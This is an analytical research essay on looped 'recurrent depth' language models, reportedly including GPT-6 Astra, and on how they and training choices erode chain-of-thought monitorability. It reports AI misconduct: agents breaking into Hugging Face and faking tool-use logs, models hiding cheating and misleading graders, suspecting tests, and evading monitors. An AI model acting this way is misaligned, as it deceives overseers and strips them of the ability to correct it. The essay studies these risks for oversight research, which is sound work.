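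Pachocki also did not specify whether he was describing Astra's current setting or the deepest one it can use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the statement would be true of a model with a "dial" set low for now. Whether such a dial would work depends on how the model was trained. Ouro gets worse with extra passes, but Geiping and colleagues' model, which The Information linked to Astra, can use them. That link makes Greenblatt's question more pressing, but it rests on an unnamed source's comparison, which may not extend to how Astra was trained.

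Another gap is that passes sharing a KV cache can extend the hidden chain from token to token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) shows how this could happen in Geiping and colleagues' cache-sharing scheme. If a model makes up to ten passes per token but has cache space for only five, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored, and the next token's first pass reads what the sixth stored. Every token therefore adds about five passes to the hidden chain, even though no single token gets more than ten.

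There is no direct evidence that Astra shares its cache this way. One reader of Baert's post objected that OpenAI's statements would then border on lies, which is a fair reason not to assume it. But Pachocki's wording doesn't rule it out, because it could refer to one token or a whole answer. A figure for Astra's opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues define it, would remove the ambiguity.

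Baert also tested whether depth predicts how well a model can reason without writing out its steps. LatentMathBench gives a model a long list of random arithmetic steps on a few variables and asks for only the final value. The list length at which Astra's success rate fell to half was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. Baert then found that on some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the answer from statistical patterns without doing every step. New versions of the test that blocked the obvious shortcuts lowered every model's score, but Astra still outperformed the others by a factor of about three. Better training could explain that lead as easily as hidden loops could. Either way, unwritten reasoning can improve by more than a factor of two when depth only doubles.

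Researchers disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger has proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text unless information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without going through words. By Roger's count, a GPT-3 forward pass takes about 400 operations, so it would need 250 passes to reach the threshold, and a model within a factor of two of GPT-4 would fall far below it. Roger counts coarser steps than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Geoffrey Irving, who has been consulting experts on circuit complexity, thinks the threshold is far too high. Irving and the experts agree so far that a depth limit has to be very low to restrict a model much, and Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

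Irving's objection also applies to ordinary transformers, since many already have dozens of layers and the larger ones may have more than a hundred. It is a stronger argument against treating any published depth figure as a safety guarantee than it is for thinking Astra passed an important threshold.

### The dispute over precedent

Greenblatt first responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that developers might keep adding hidden computation until models reasoned almost entirely without words. He gave the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He helped investigate it and relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked records of their own tool use, and he argued that with more hidden reasoning they could have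 built a consistent false story without any sign of it in the text.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. That red line was an informal norm, and the closest thing to a written version is the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out. It recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability. It cited Geiping and colleagues' work but didn't forbid looping.

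Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. He wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Kahn found that several other safety experts shared this concern and were less troubled by Astra's own reasoning than by the example it set.

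Pachocki also feared a race. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He worried that competitors might abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had, while Kokotajlo worried that they might do so because OpenAI had shown that looping works. Both could be right, and Pachocki's concern would apply even if Astra didn't use loops.

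Raschka defends looping on engineering grounds, calling it "just a tiny architectural tweak". Raschka thinks The Information overestimates its contribution to Astra and that most of the improvement came from better training recipes and data. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. If Raschka is right, competitors have less reason to copy the design, but OpenAI would also lose less by dropping it, which weakens the case for taking even a small risk with it.

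The comparison with ordinary layers is sound for a model of a given depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* tentatively suggests that a looped model is slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of equal depth, because reusing the same weights limits what it can compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, although he thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", welcomed Pachocki's clarification as great news but urged companies to go no further.

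Developers can add depth more easily to a looped model than to one built from ordinary layers. Adding ordinary layers makes training slower and more expensive, and developers can't add more when the model is answering a question. A looped model can do most of its training with few passes and might then learn to use more after a little further training. This makes the safety researchers' argument about precedent stronger than their argument about Astra.

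How much stronger depends on whether more loops help, a condition Greenblatt also set. If Astra makes only a few passes and more would bring little benefit, he wrote, the development would be "a lot less concerning". The published evidence so far favours this milder reading. A literature summary in the same post, which its author had Claude Fable write, cites a 2026 study in which standard looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version could be trained with up to 12. The summary also cites 2025 work in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each further gain would require about twice as many passes as the last. Nobody has published a test of many loops at frontier scale, and a better training method could quickly make more loops useful.

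How much extra depth would be dangerous is also uncertain. The post's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to plan a robust scheme of faked tool calls, but thinks that 10 or 20 times might be. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage. Both estimates are informal, and extra loops may do less than extra layers, but the estimates suggest that going from two passes to three matters much less than going from two to thirty.

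### OpenAI's disclosures since September

Pachocki's promised explanation came within days, in the essay *An Alien Mind*. Mowshowitz quotes its list of causes for the decline in monitorability: models work in more complex settings, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing. The list doesn't include architecture. Astra's system card has a chapter of almost 30 pages on monitorability, far more than most model releases devote to the subject. However, its tests measure behaviour and can't reveal the number of loops.

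OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), excerpted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that Astra and Sol both do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. One would expect these results from either deeper looping or better training.

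Pachocki's statement about depth covered OpenAI's "present" frontier models in September. GPT-6.2 Astra may well share GPT-6 Astra's architecture, given its name and how soon it followed, but a statement made before its release can't establish its depth. A forecaster should record the two models separately and list GPT-6.2 Astra's depth as unknown until OpenAI or a credible report gives more information.

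Regulators may learn the facts before the public does. The Next Web reports that under the EU's code of practice, the monitorability reporting requested in the 2025 paper becomes a filing to the European AI Office. Redwood Research wants companies to go further and regularly publish externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, or hidden communication between copies of a model. Such disclosures would have quickly settled most of September's argument.

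### Where other developers stand

Whether Anthropic uses recurrent depth is unknown, and there is only outside speculation. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (April 2026) described *OpenMythos*, an attempt to reconstruct the model in code, which assumes a looped block between ordinary opening and closing layers. Its developers say the reconstruction is theoretical, based on public research and speculation, and has no connection to Anthropic. One commenter on the post about Astra's architecture recalled that people had also pointed to Mythos's sudden improvement on a graph-search test, a kind of task on which loops help in theory. A larger or better-trained model could also improve there. Baert tried to run LatentMathBench on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as possible reverse engineering.

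Z.ai is the clearest case because it has acknowledged looping in GLM-5.4, by far the largest confirmed looped model. Without benchmark scores, nobody can tell whether it meets the frontier test. Thinking Machines Lab has confirmed looping in a smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported for GPT-6 Astra, unknown for GPT-6.2 | Anonymous source, not denied by Pachocki |
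| Anthropic | Unknown | Outside speculation only |
| Google, xAI, Meta | Unknown | No finding either way |
| Z.ai | Confirmed, frontier status unproven | Company statement on GLM-5.4 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Confirmed in a smaller model | Company statement on Inkling 2 Mini |
| Boss Zhipin | Confirmed in a small model | Technical report on Nanbeige4.2-3B |
| ByteDance | Confirmed in research models | Ouro |
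| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Open to checking | Published weights |

The entry for Google, xAI and Meta is missing information, which doesn't mean the companies refused to comment. Nanda's remarks about Astra were a personal view and aren't evidence about Gemini's design. Anyone can check DeepSeek's and Moonshot's released models for repeated layers, although a closed prototype could differ.

Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Z.ai, two developers use looping at the frontier if GLM-5.4 qualifies and The Information is right. The number could be as low as zero, because no frontier use is confirmed except possibly Z.ai's, or as high as six if every developer whose use is unknown turns out to use looping.

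The first three months after the Astra report give the precedent argument mixed support. GLM-5.4 shows that a large developer was willing to use looping soon afterwards, but Z.ai may have started work on it long before September. Nanbeige and Loopie came out before the report. None of the confirmed newcomers uses more than three passes.

### Two very different lags

Astra was released 8.1 years after the first paper on recurrent depth and 1.6 years after Geiping and colleagues' model. If GLM-5.4 proves to be a frontier model, measuring to its release instead makes both lags about two months longer. The table compares these lags with those for the earlier techniques.

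| Technique and first frontier use | Years from first paper | Years from first large-scale demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, GPT-4 (reported) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Speculative decoding, DeepSeek-V3 and Google products (confirmed) | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek-V3 (confirmed) | 5 to 6 | 2.3 |
| Recurrent depth, Astra (reported) | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Recurrent depth, GLM-5.4 (confirmed, if it qualifies) | 8.3 | 1.8 |

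Looping was the slowest of the four techniques to be adopted if the count starts in 2018, and the fastest if it starts in 2025. The Information's link between Astra and Geiping and colleagues' paper gives a reason to start in 2025 that doesn't rely only on hindsight. If OpenAI drew on that paper, it adopted the idea in even less than 1.6 years, since it must have chosen Astra's architecture well before the release. But OpenAI could also have been working on loops before the paper appeared, in which case the short lag mostly reflects when academics published. The eight-year lag has the opposite problem of starting too early, because for most of that time nobody had shown that looping worked in a large language model.

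## Separating architecture from other causes of less readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Looping may be the cause, but OpenAI also changed Astra's training data and reinforcement learning, and either change could have had the same effect. Slowing the spread of looping would protect readable reasoning if architecture caused most of the decline, but otherwise ordinary transformers could lose readable reasoning too.

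### How OpenAI measured the decline

OpenAI tested Astra with evaluations from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In some tests, a hint or other change is made to the task, and the monitor has to determine whether this influenced Astra's answer. In others, it has to determine which steps Astra took on a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether Astra cheated. The monitor reads the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

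The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when cheating is rare. If one run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero.

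Hints are also a problem because they often don't change the answer, which leaves the monitor nothing to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that makes the score less sensitive to such cases. OpenAI also left out results for Astra where fewer than 10% of the questions showed a detectable effect.

### Shorter and sometimes empty reasoning

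On average across the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better, partly because in two of the tests Astra's final answers revealed more about what had influenced them. Some of the other gains came from quirks in the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work, and the model starts leaving its chain of thought empty in 30% of the runs where it cheats. If the monitor misses all of those runs, it catches only 63% of cheating, and its score falls from 0.81 to 0.57, even though the remaining text is as readable as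 before.

When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests: SHADE-Arena, a set of coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, and a set of health questions with missing evidence. Astra remained harder to monitor on two others, where OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers but the reason given in the chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. On the coding tasks, a gap also remained between short chains of thought of equal length, partly because Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a rule.

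The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra separately. It could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

Matching the lengths shows how the decline happened without identifying its cause. A model would write less if it did more hidden computation, or if it made fewer mistakes, which is the explanation Raschka favours. Architecture could therefore explain much of the shortening or almost none of it. It is a less natural explanation for the euphemisms, because there is no obvious reason extra depth would make a model's wording milder.

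### Control over the written reasoning

OpenAI also used CoT-Control to test how well Astra can shape its chain of thought on request. The test pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. In those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol scored 48%.

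OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase. It is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. Earlier scores offer some independent support. The odds of following an instruction rose about 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Control was already growing at least as fast before Astra, which reportedly introduced looping, although Sol's architecture isn't public either.

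Evidence from Google's models supports the same conclusion. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. No report links that model to looping.

Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause, but it doesn't always have this effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models' control over their chains of thought. Control fell by more than a factor of ten in a small open model during reinforcement learning, but it rose in Astra. Other kinds of training can also increase control. METR (2026) found that fine-tuning models on one set of instructions about their reasoning raised their control on CoT-Control by an average of 5.9%,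 or 5.0% excluding the instruction most similar to the training.

Architecture could still have an indirect effect. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased along with what it can do without one. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can fill its chain of thought with whatever the instruction asks for. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra used its chain of thought to describe a sunlit desk and a mug, then correctly answered a history question. If loops helped Astra reason without writing, they may also have contributed to its control.

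Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

### What models can do without writing

Architecture matters most for how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this with the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought.

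Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. They stopped each model from writing any reasoning before its answer, then fitted a curve to its success rate against the time people need for each question. A model's horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50% success. They measured human times for some benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for others. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes.

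The horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Over seven years, that is roughly a hundredfold increase, and it happened before anyone reported looping in a frontier model. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. These figures show how much a model could do without writing, not how much it hides, and better prompting could raise them.

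AISI's estimate for Astra is far above this trend. On competition mathematics, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The two models came out less than nine months apart. Over eight months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 at the central rate and 2.8 at the fastest rate in the interval, which leaves a factor of between three and five unexplained.

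Contamination could account for some of that. OpenAI reports AISI's warning that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen similar problems in training. AISI also tested only mathematics, while Ward and colleagues combined many subjects. But at least some of the gain is probably real. OpenAI separately found that Astra could do many more tasks with its reasoning turned off, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. Astra also kept its lead on LatentMathBench after Baert blocked the obvious shortcuts.

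### What better text prediction explains

A trend over time is a crude baseline because a developer can train a much stronger model in a few months. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a better one. Better prediction should improve unwritten reasoning in any architecture, because predicting the next word of a proof or a program often requires working out several steps at once.

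OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026) examined four possible causes of declining monitorability. It measured monitorability indirectly, through what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Lower perplexity before further training and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

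In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the first two causes make writing less necessary, while the other two make it easier for a model to write something misleading. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

In September, Pachocki attributed the worsening trend to reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). His statement and the study's can both be true if training accounts for most of the decline and architecture adds to it. But given the study, we can no longer safely read his statement as ruling out architecture.

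The December post by draganover, which links better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning, also argues that architecture can add to the effect. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the most specific figures from it, which are provisional because an AI reported them. Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 8 above it on another. Astra looks normal on OpenAI's trend line because that line includes Astra.

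Including an unusual model when fitting a trend can make that model look much less unusual. Suppose four models improve by one doubling of the horizon at each equal step in perplexity, and a fifth model, one step further on, improves by three. The fifth model is two doublings above a line fitted to the first four, but only 0.8 doublings above a line fitted to all five, because including it makes the line steeper.

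An unusually good result doesn't show that loops caused it. Reinforcement learning, contamination or training data with many short solutions could also lift a model above the line. A standard deviation calculated from a handful of models is also unreliable.

Comparing models at equal perplexity can also hide part of architecture's effect. SMELT's looped models predicted text better than ordinary models trained with the same computation. If Astra's loops lowered its perplexity, we would attribute that part of the improvement to better prediction instead of architecture. The distance above the line measures only what architecture adds beyond better prediction.

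On this evidence, architecture could well explain some of the jump in Astra's unwritten reasoning, but it probably explains little of the model's control over its written reasoning. Perplexity improves with almost every new generation, so models from a developer that avoided loops would still do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes a problem broader than one design, with several properties that make AI systems monitorable weakening at once.

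### Pressure on the text itself

Training can also make reasoning less informative without changing what a model can do in its hidden states. The clearest evidence comes from Google, which mistakenly applied a penalty for cheating to a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model.

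During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the frequency of such mentions was about the same at the end as at the start. This is much stronger evidence of causation than any comparison between Astra and Sol, because the effect disappeared when Google removed the pressure on the reasoning.

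Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind to Astra.

That assurance is about grading the reasoning directly and may not cover rewards for brevity. A developer can penalize a model for every token without judging what the text contains. The model then learns to drop whatever doesn't help it reach the right answer, and a remark such as "this breaks the rules" rarely helps. This pressure exists in every architecture because customers want faster and cheaper answers.

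Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an experiment that included a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression. The researchers then rewarded the model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, measured as

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits of information. Computing the reward doesn't require a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. Monitorability improved in the compressed model and in two others that training had damaged in different ways.

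This suggests that developers can undo some of the damage from training. The method may not work as well for a model that writes little because it no longer needs to. Such a model might learn to write more, but monitoring would again depend on its propensity to do so.

### A comparison that would isolate architecture

To separate these causes, a developer would have to train models that are equally capable but differ in depth. *Monitoring Monitorability* made a similar comparison and found that at equal capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model that reasons less, though the smaller model costs more to run. But larger models usually have both more layers and more parameters, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

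Four models would be enough for a basic test:

| Model | Separate layers | Passes | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 1 | Standard amount |
| Looped | 24 | 2 | Standard amount |
| Deep | 48 | 1 | Standard amount |
| Ordinary, trained longer | 24 | 1 | Enough to match the looped model's perplexity |

The most important comparison is between the looped model and the ordinary model trained for longer. They predict text equally well, so a difference in their no-CoT time horizons would suggest that depth is the cause. Comparing the looped and deep models would show whether looping has an effect beyond the depth it adds.

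Suppose the horizons are two minutes for the ordinary model, four for the one trained longer and six for the looped model. Looping has then tripled the horizon. Better prediction alone would have doubled it, and depth adds a further factor of 1.5. A developer that reached the same perplexity without loops would avoid only the factor of 1.5.

The models would then need identical reinforcement learning, with no grading of the reasoning and no reward for brevity. Researchers could adjust how long each model reasons until all four solve the same share of tasks, then compare g-mean², control and the number of empty chains of thought. They shouldn't equalize the lengths of the reasoning at this stage, because shorter reasoning may be one of the effects of depth. A second set of runs, with a reward for brevity, would show whether that reward makes deeper models drop their written reasoning more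 readily. Each model would also need several training runs, since chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the effect of a second pass.

Researchers could do a cheaper version with Geiping and colleagues' model, which can run different numbers of loops with the same weights. They could reduce the number of loops, let the model write more until its accuracy recovers, and measure how much easier it is to monitor. But that model struggles with school mathematics, so the result might not apply to a model that can plan a cyberattack. Z.ai is in a better position to test a large model because it added loops to GLM-5.4 partway through training. It could take the version saved just before that change, finish training it without loops, and compare the result with GLM-5.4.

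## What could slow adoption

Recurrent depth and latent feedback have a safety drawback that mixture of experts, speculative decoding and quantization do not, which could slow their adoption. Developers might hold back because they need the reasoning text, have made commitments, or face questions from regulators. So far, these reasons apply much more strongly to designs that replace the text than to a model that runs its layers twice.

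### Developers read the text too

OpenAI uses its models' written reasoning to monitor them. Its monitors read the chain of thought in all of Astra's tool-using work, including training runs and evaluations. Inside the company, the system can page staff who can stop the work. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers' use at "significant compute cost".

Readable reasoning also helps OpenAI interpret its own safety tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore exclude the cases where either model showed these signs, and it found that Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Without readable reasoning, OpenAI would have had much more trouble telling whether a model behaved well only because it suspected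 a test.

Investigators also need the reasoning text, as Greenblatt did after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its controls in response to that incident, and later paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards for Astra. A developer will evidently accept some delay soon after an incident.

The need to monitor reasoning is a weaker restraint on adoption than it seems, because monitors can often detect misbehavior from a model's actions alone. OpenAI expects this to be true of many highly destructive acts. Readable reasoning matters more for subtle cases, such as a model that deliberately does poor safety research. These cases are rare and their cost is hard to estimate, while a cheaper model saves money on every answer.

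A model's written reasoning does not always explain its faults. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In reasoning models, the system found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought.

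OpenAI released Astra after measuring a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. It argued that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and it treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. A developer that reasons this way can accept some loss of legibility with each model, but would find it much harder to give up the text altogether because its monitors, tests and investigations all use that text.

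### Commitments with ways out

In a 2025 joint paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, went further. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

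A model with two passes arguably complies with the Forum's recommendations because it still has to write out long reasoning, but a model that feeds hidden states back over thousands of steps does not comply. The Forum gives the example of a developer who turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the chain of thought much less legible. Limited looping, by contrast, offers a useful gain in capability for what may be a small loss of legibility. The Forum's brief also allows other considerations to override its recommendations.

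The Forum also chose not to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, because doing so would tempt them to train the text to look presentable. That is a good reason, but without publication, rivals and the public cannot check whether anyone follows the norm.

OpenAI made a firmer-sounding commitment in Astra's September system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside its training. The card includes no score or test that defines the limit. It also allows other methods to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, such as monitoring a model's internal activations or training it to confess. When GPT-6.2 Astra proved better at evading monitors in some tests two months later, nobody could tell from the commitment how close that came to the limit.

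### What the law makes developers report

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a form that includes a general description of the model's architecture, according to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*. For the most capable models, they also send the EU's AI Office a report on risks and mitigations before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

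Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that risk assessment should include the computing resources available when a model runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. If an operator can increase the number of times a model loops through its layers, the assessment should therefore cover the highest setting as well as the one tested at launch. But the code also makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk, and a "general description" of a transformer could easily leave out how many times each layer runs.

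Outside evaluators may learn more about models before release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises an appendix under which signatories give qualified evaluators adequate access, such as access to activations and chains of thought. Developers can skip this step if the model is proven to be as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

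The European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. Its powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but does not specifically require them to disclose architecture or monitorability.

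These are reporting duties, and none bans an architecture, so they probably won't delay limited looping. They would make it harder for a developer to replace most of its model's text, because the developer would have to explain to a regulator what its monitors could still read.

### Reading hidden states instead

Both the Forum's norm and OpenAI's limit allow substitutes, so better tools for reading hidden states would weaken the case for delaying adoption. The most developed candidate is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

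An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes one hidden state and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured as

share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average state)

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which brought the share to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

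Descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have exposed things a model didn't write down. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. Its output didn't mention a grader, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead one. NLAs also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

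Anthropic also gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating a small Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor usually missed the motive even with NLAs, finding it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

NLAs take too much compute to replace routine monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reading only a sample of tokens misses things. When they applied NLAs to 50 tokens from each response in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, they detected less suspicion of being tested than Claude had stated openly.

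A deeper problem is that NLAs often invent details about the text a model has read. An auditor can check those details against the text, but NLAs could also invent details about the model's reasoning, which are usually impossible for an auditor to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the right hidden state. The description can still be wrong about what that state does.

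*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description could be matched to its hidden state among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time after one claim in it was falsified. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while swapping in the description of a different state increased it by 23.86 degrees. Training an NLA on reconstruction therefore does very little to make any single claim accurate, even the one an overseer cares about.

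Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs help predict behaviour. An AI predictor read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The predictor did no better with NLAs, or with two other tools for reading hidden states, than with the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the NLA's output in only 0.6% of cases. The main tests used open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, so NLAs for frontier models may do better.

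NLAs are also improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by briefly rewarding accuracy at the end of training. They tried describing the average of neighbouring hidden states, so that a window of 64 tokens would need one description instead of 64. Averaging helped expose made-up facts, which leave traces across a passage, but it hid a secret word that appeared most clearly at a single point.

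In one experiment directly relevant to hidden reasoning, they had a model answer mathematics problems immediately, then checked whether the NLA named a plausible method. The NLA got better at this early in training and then got worse, even as its reconstruction kept improving. For now, NLAs are useful for finding things an auditor should look into, but fall well short of the "similar levels of insight" that the Forum's norm requires.

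### Could hidden reasoning be easier to read?

Some people expect latent reasoning to be easier to interpret than text in the long run. Training may turn written reasoning into a compressed private language anyway, with each thought spread over many tokens. If a latent-reasoning model puts a whole step into one hidden state, researchers would at least know which state to examine.

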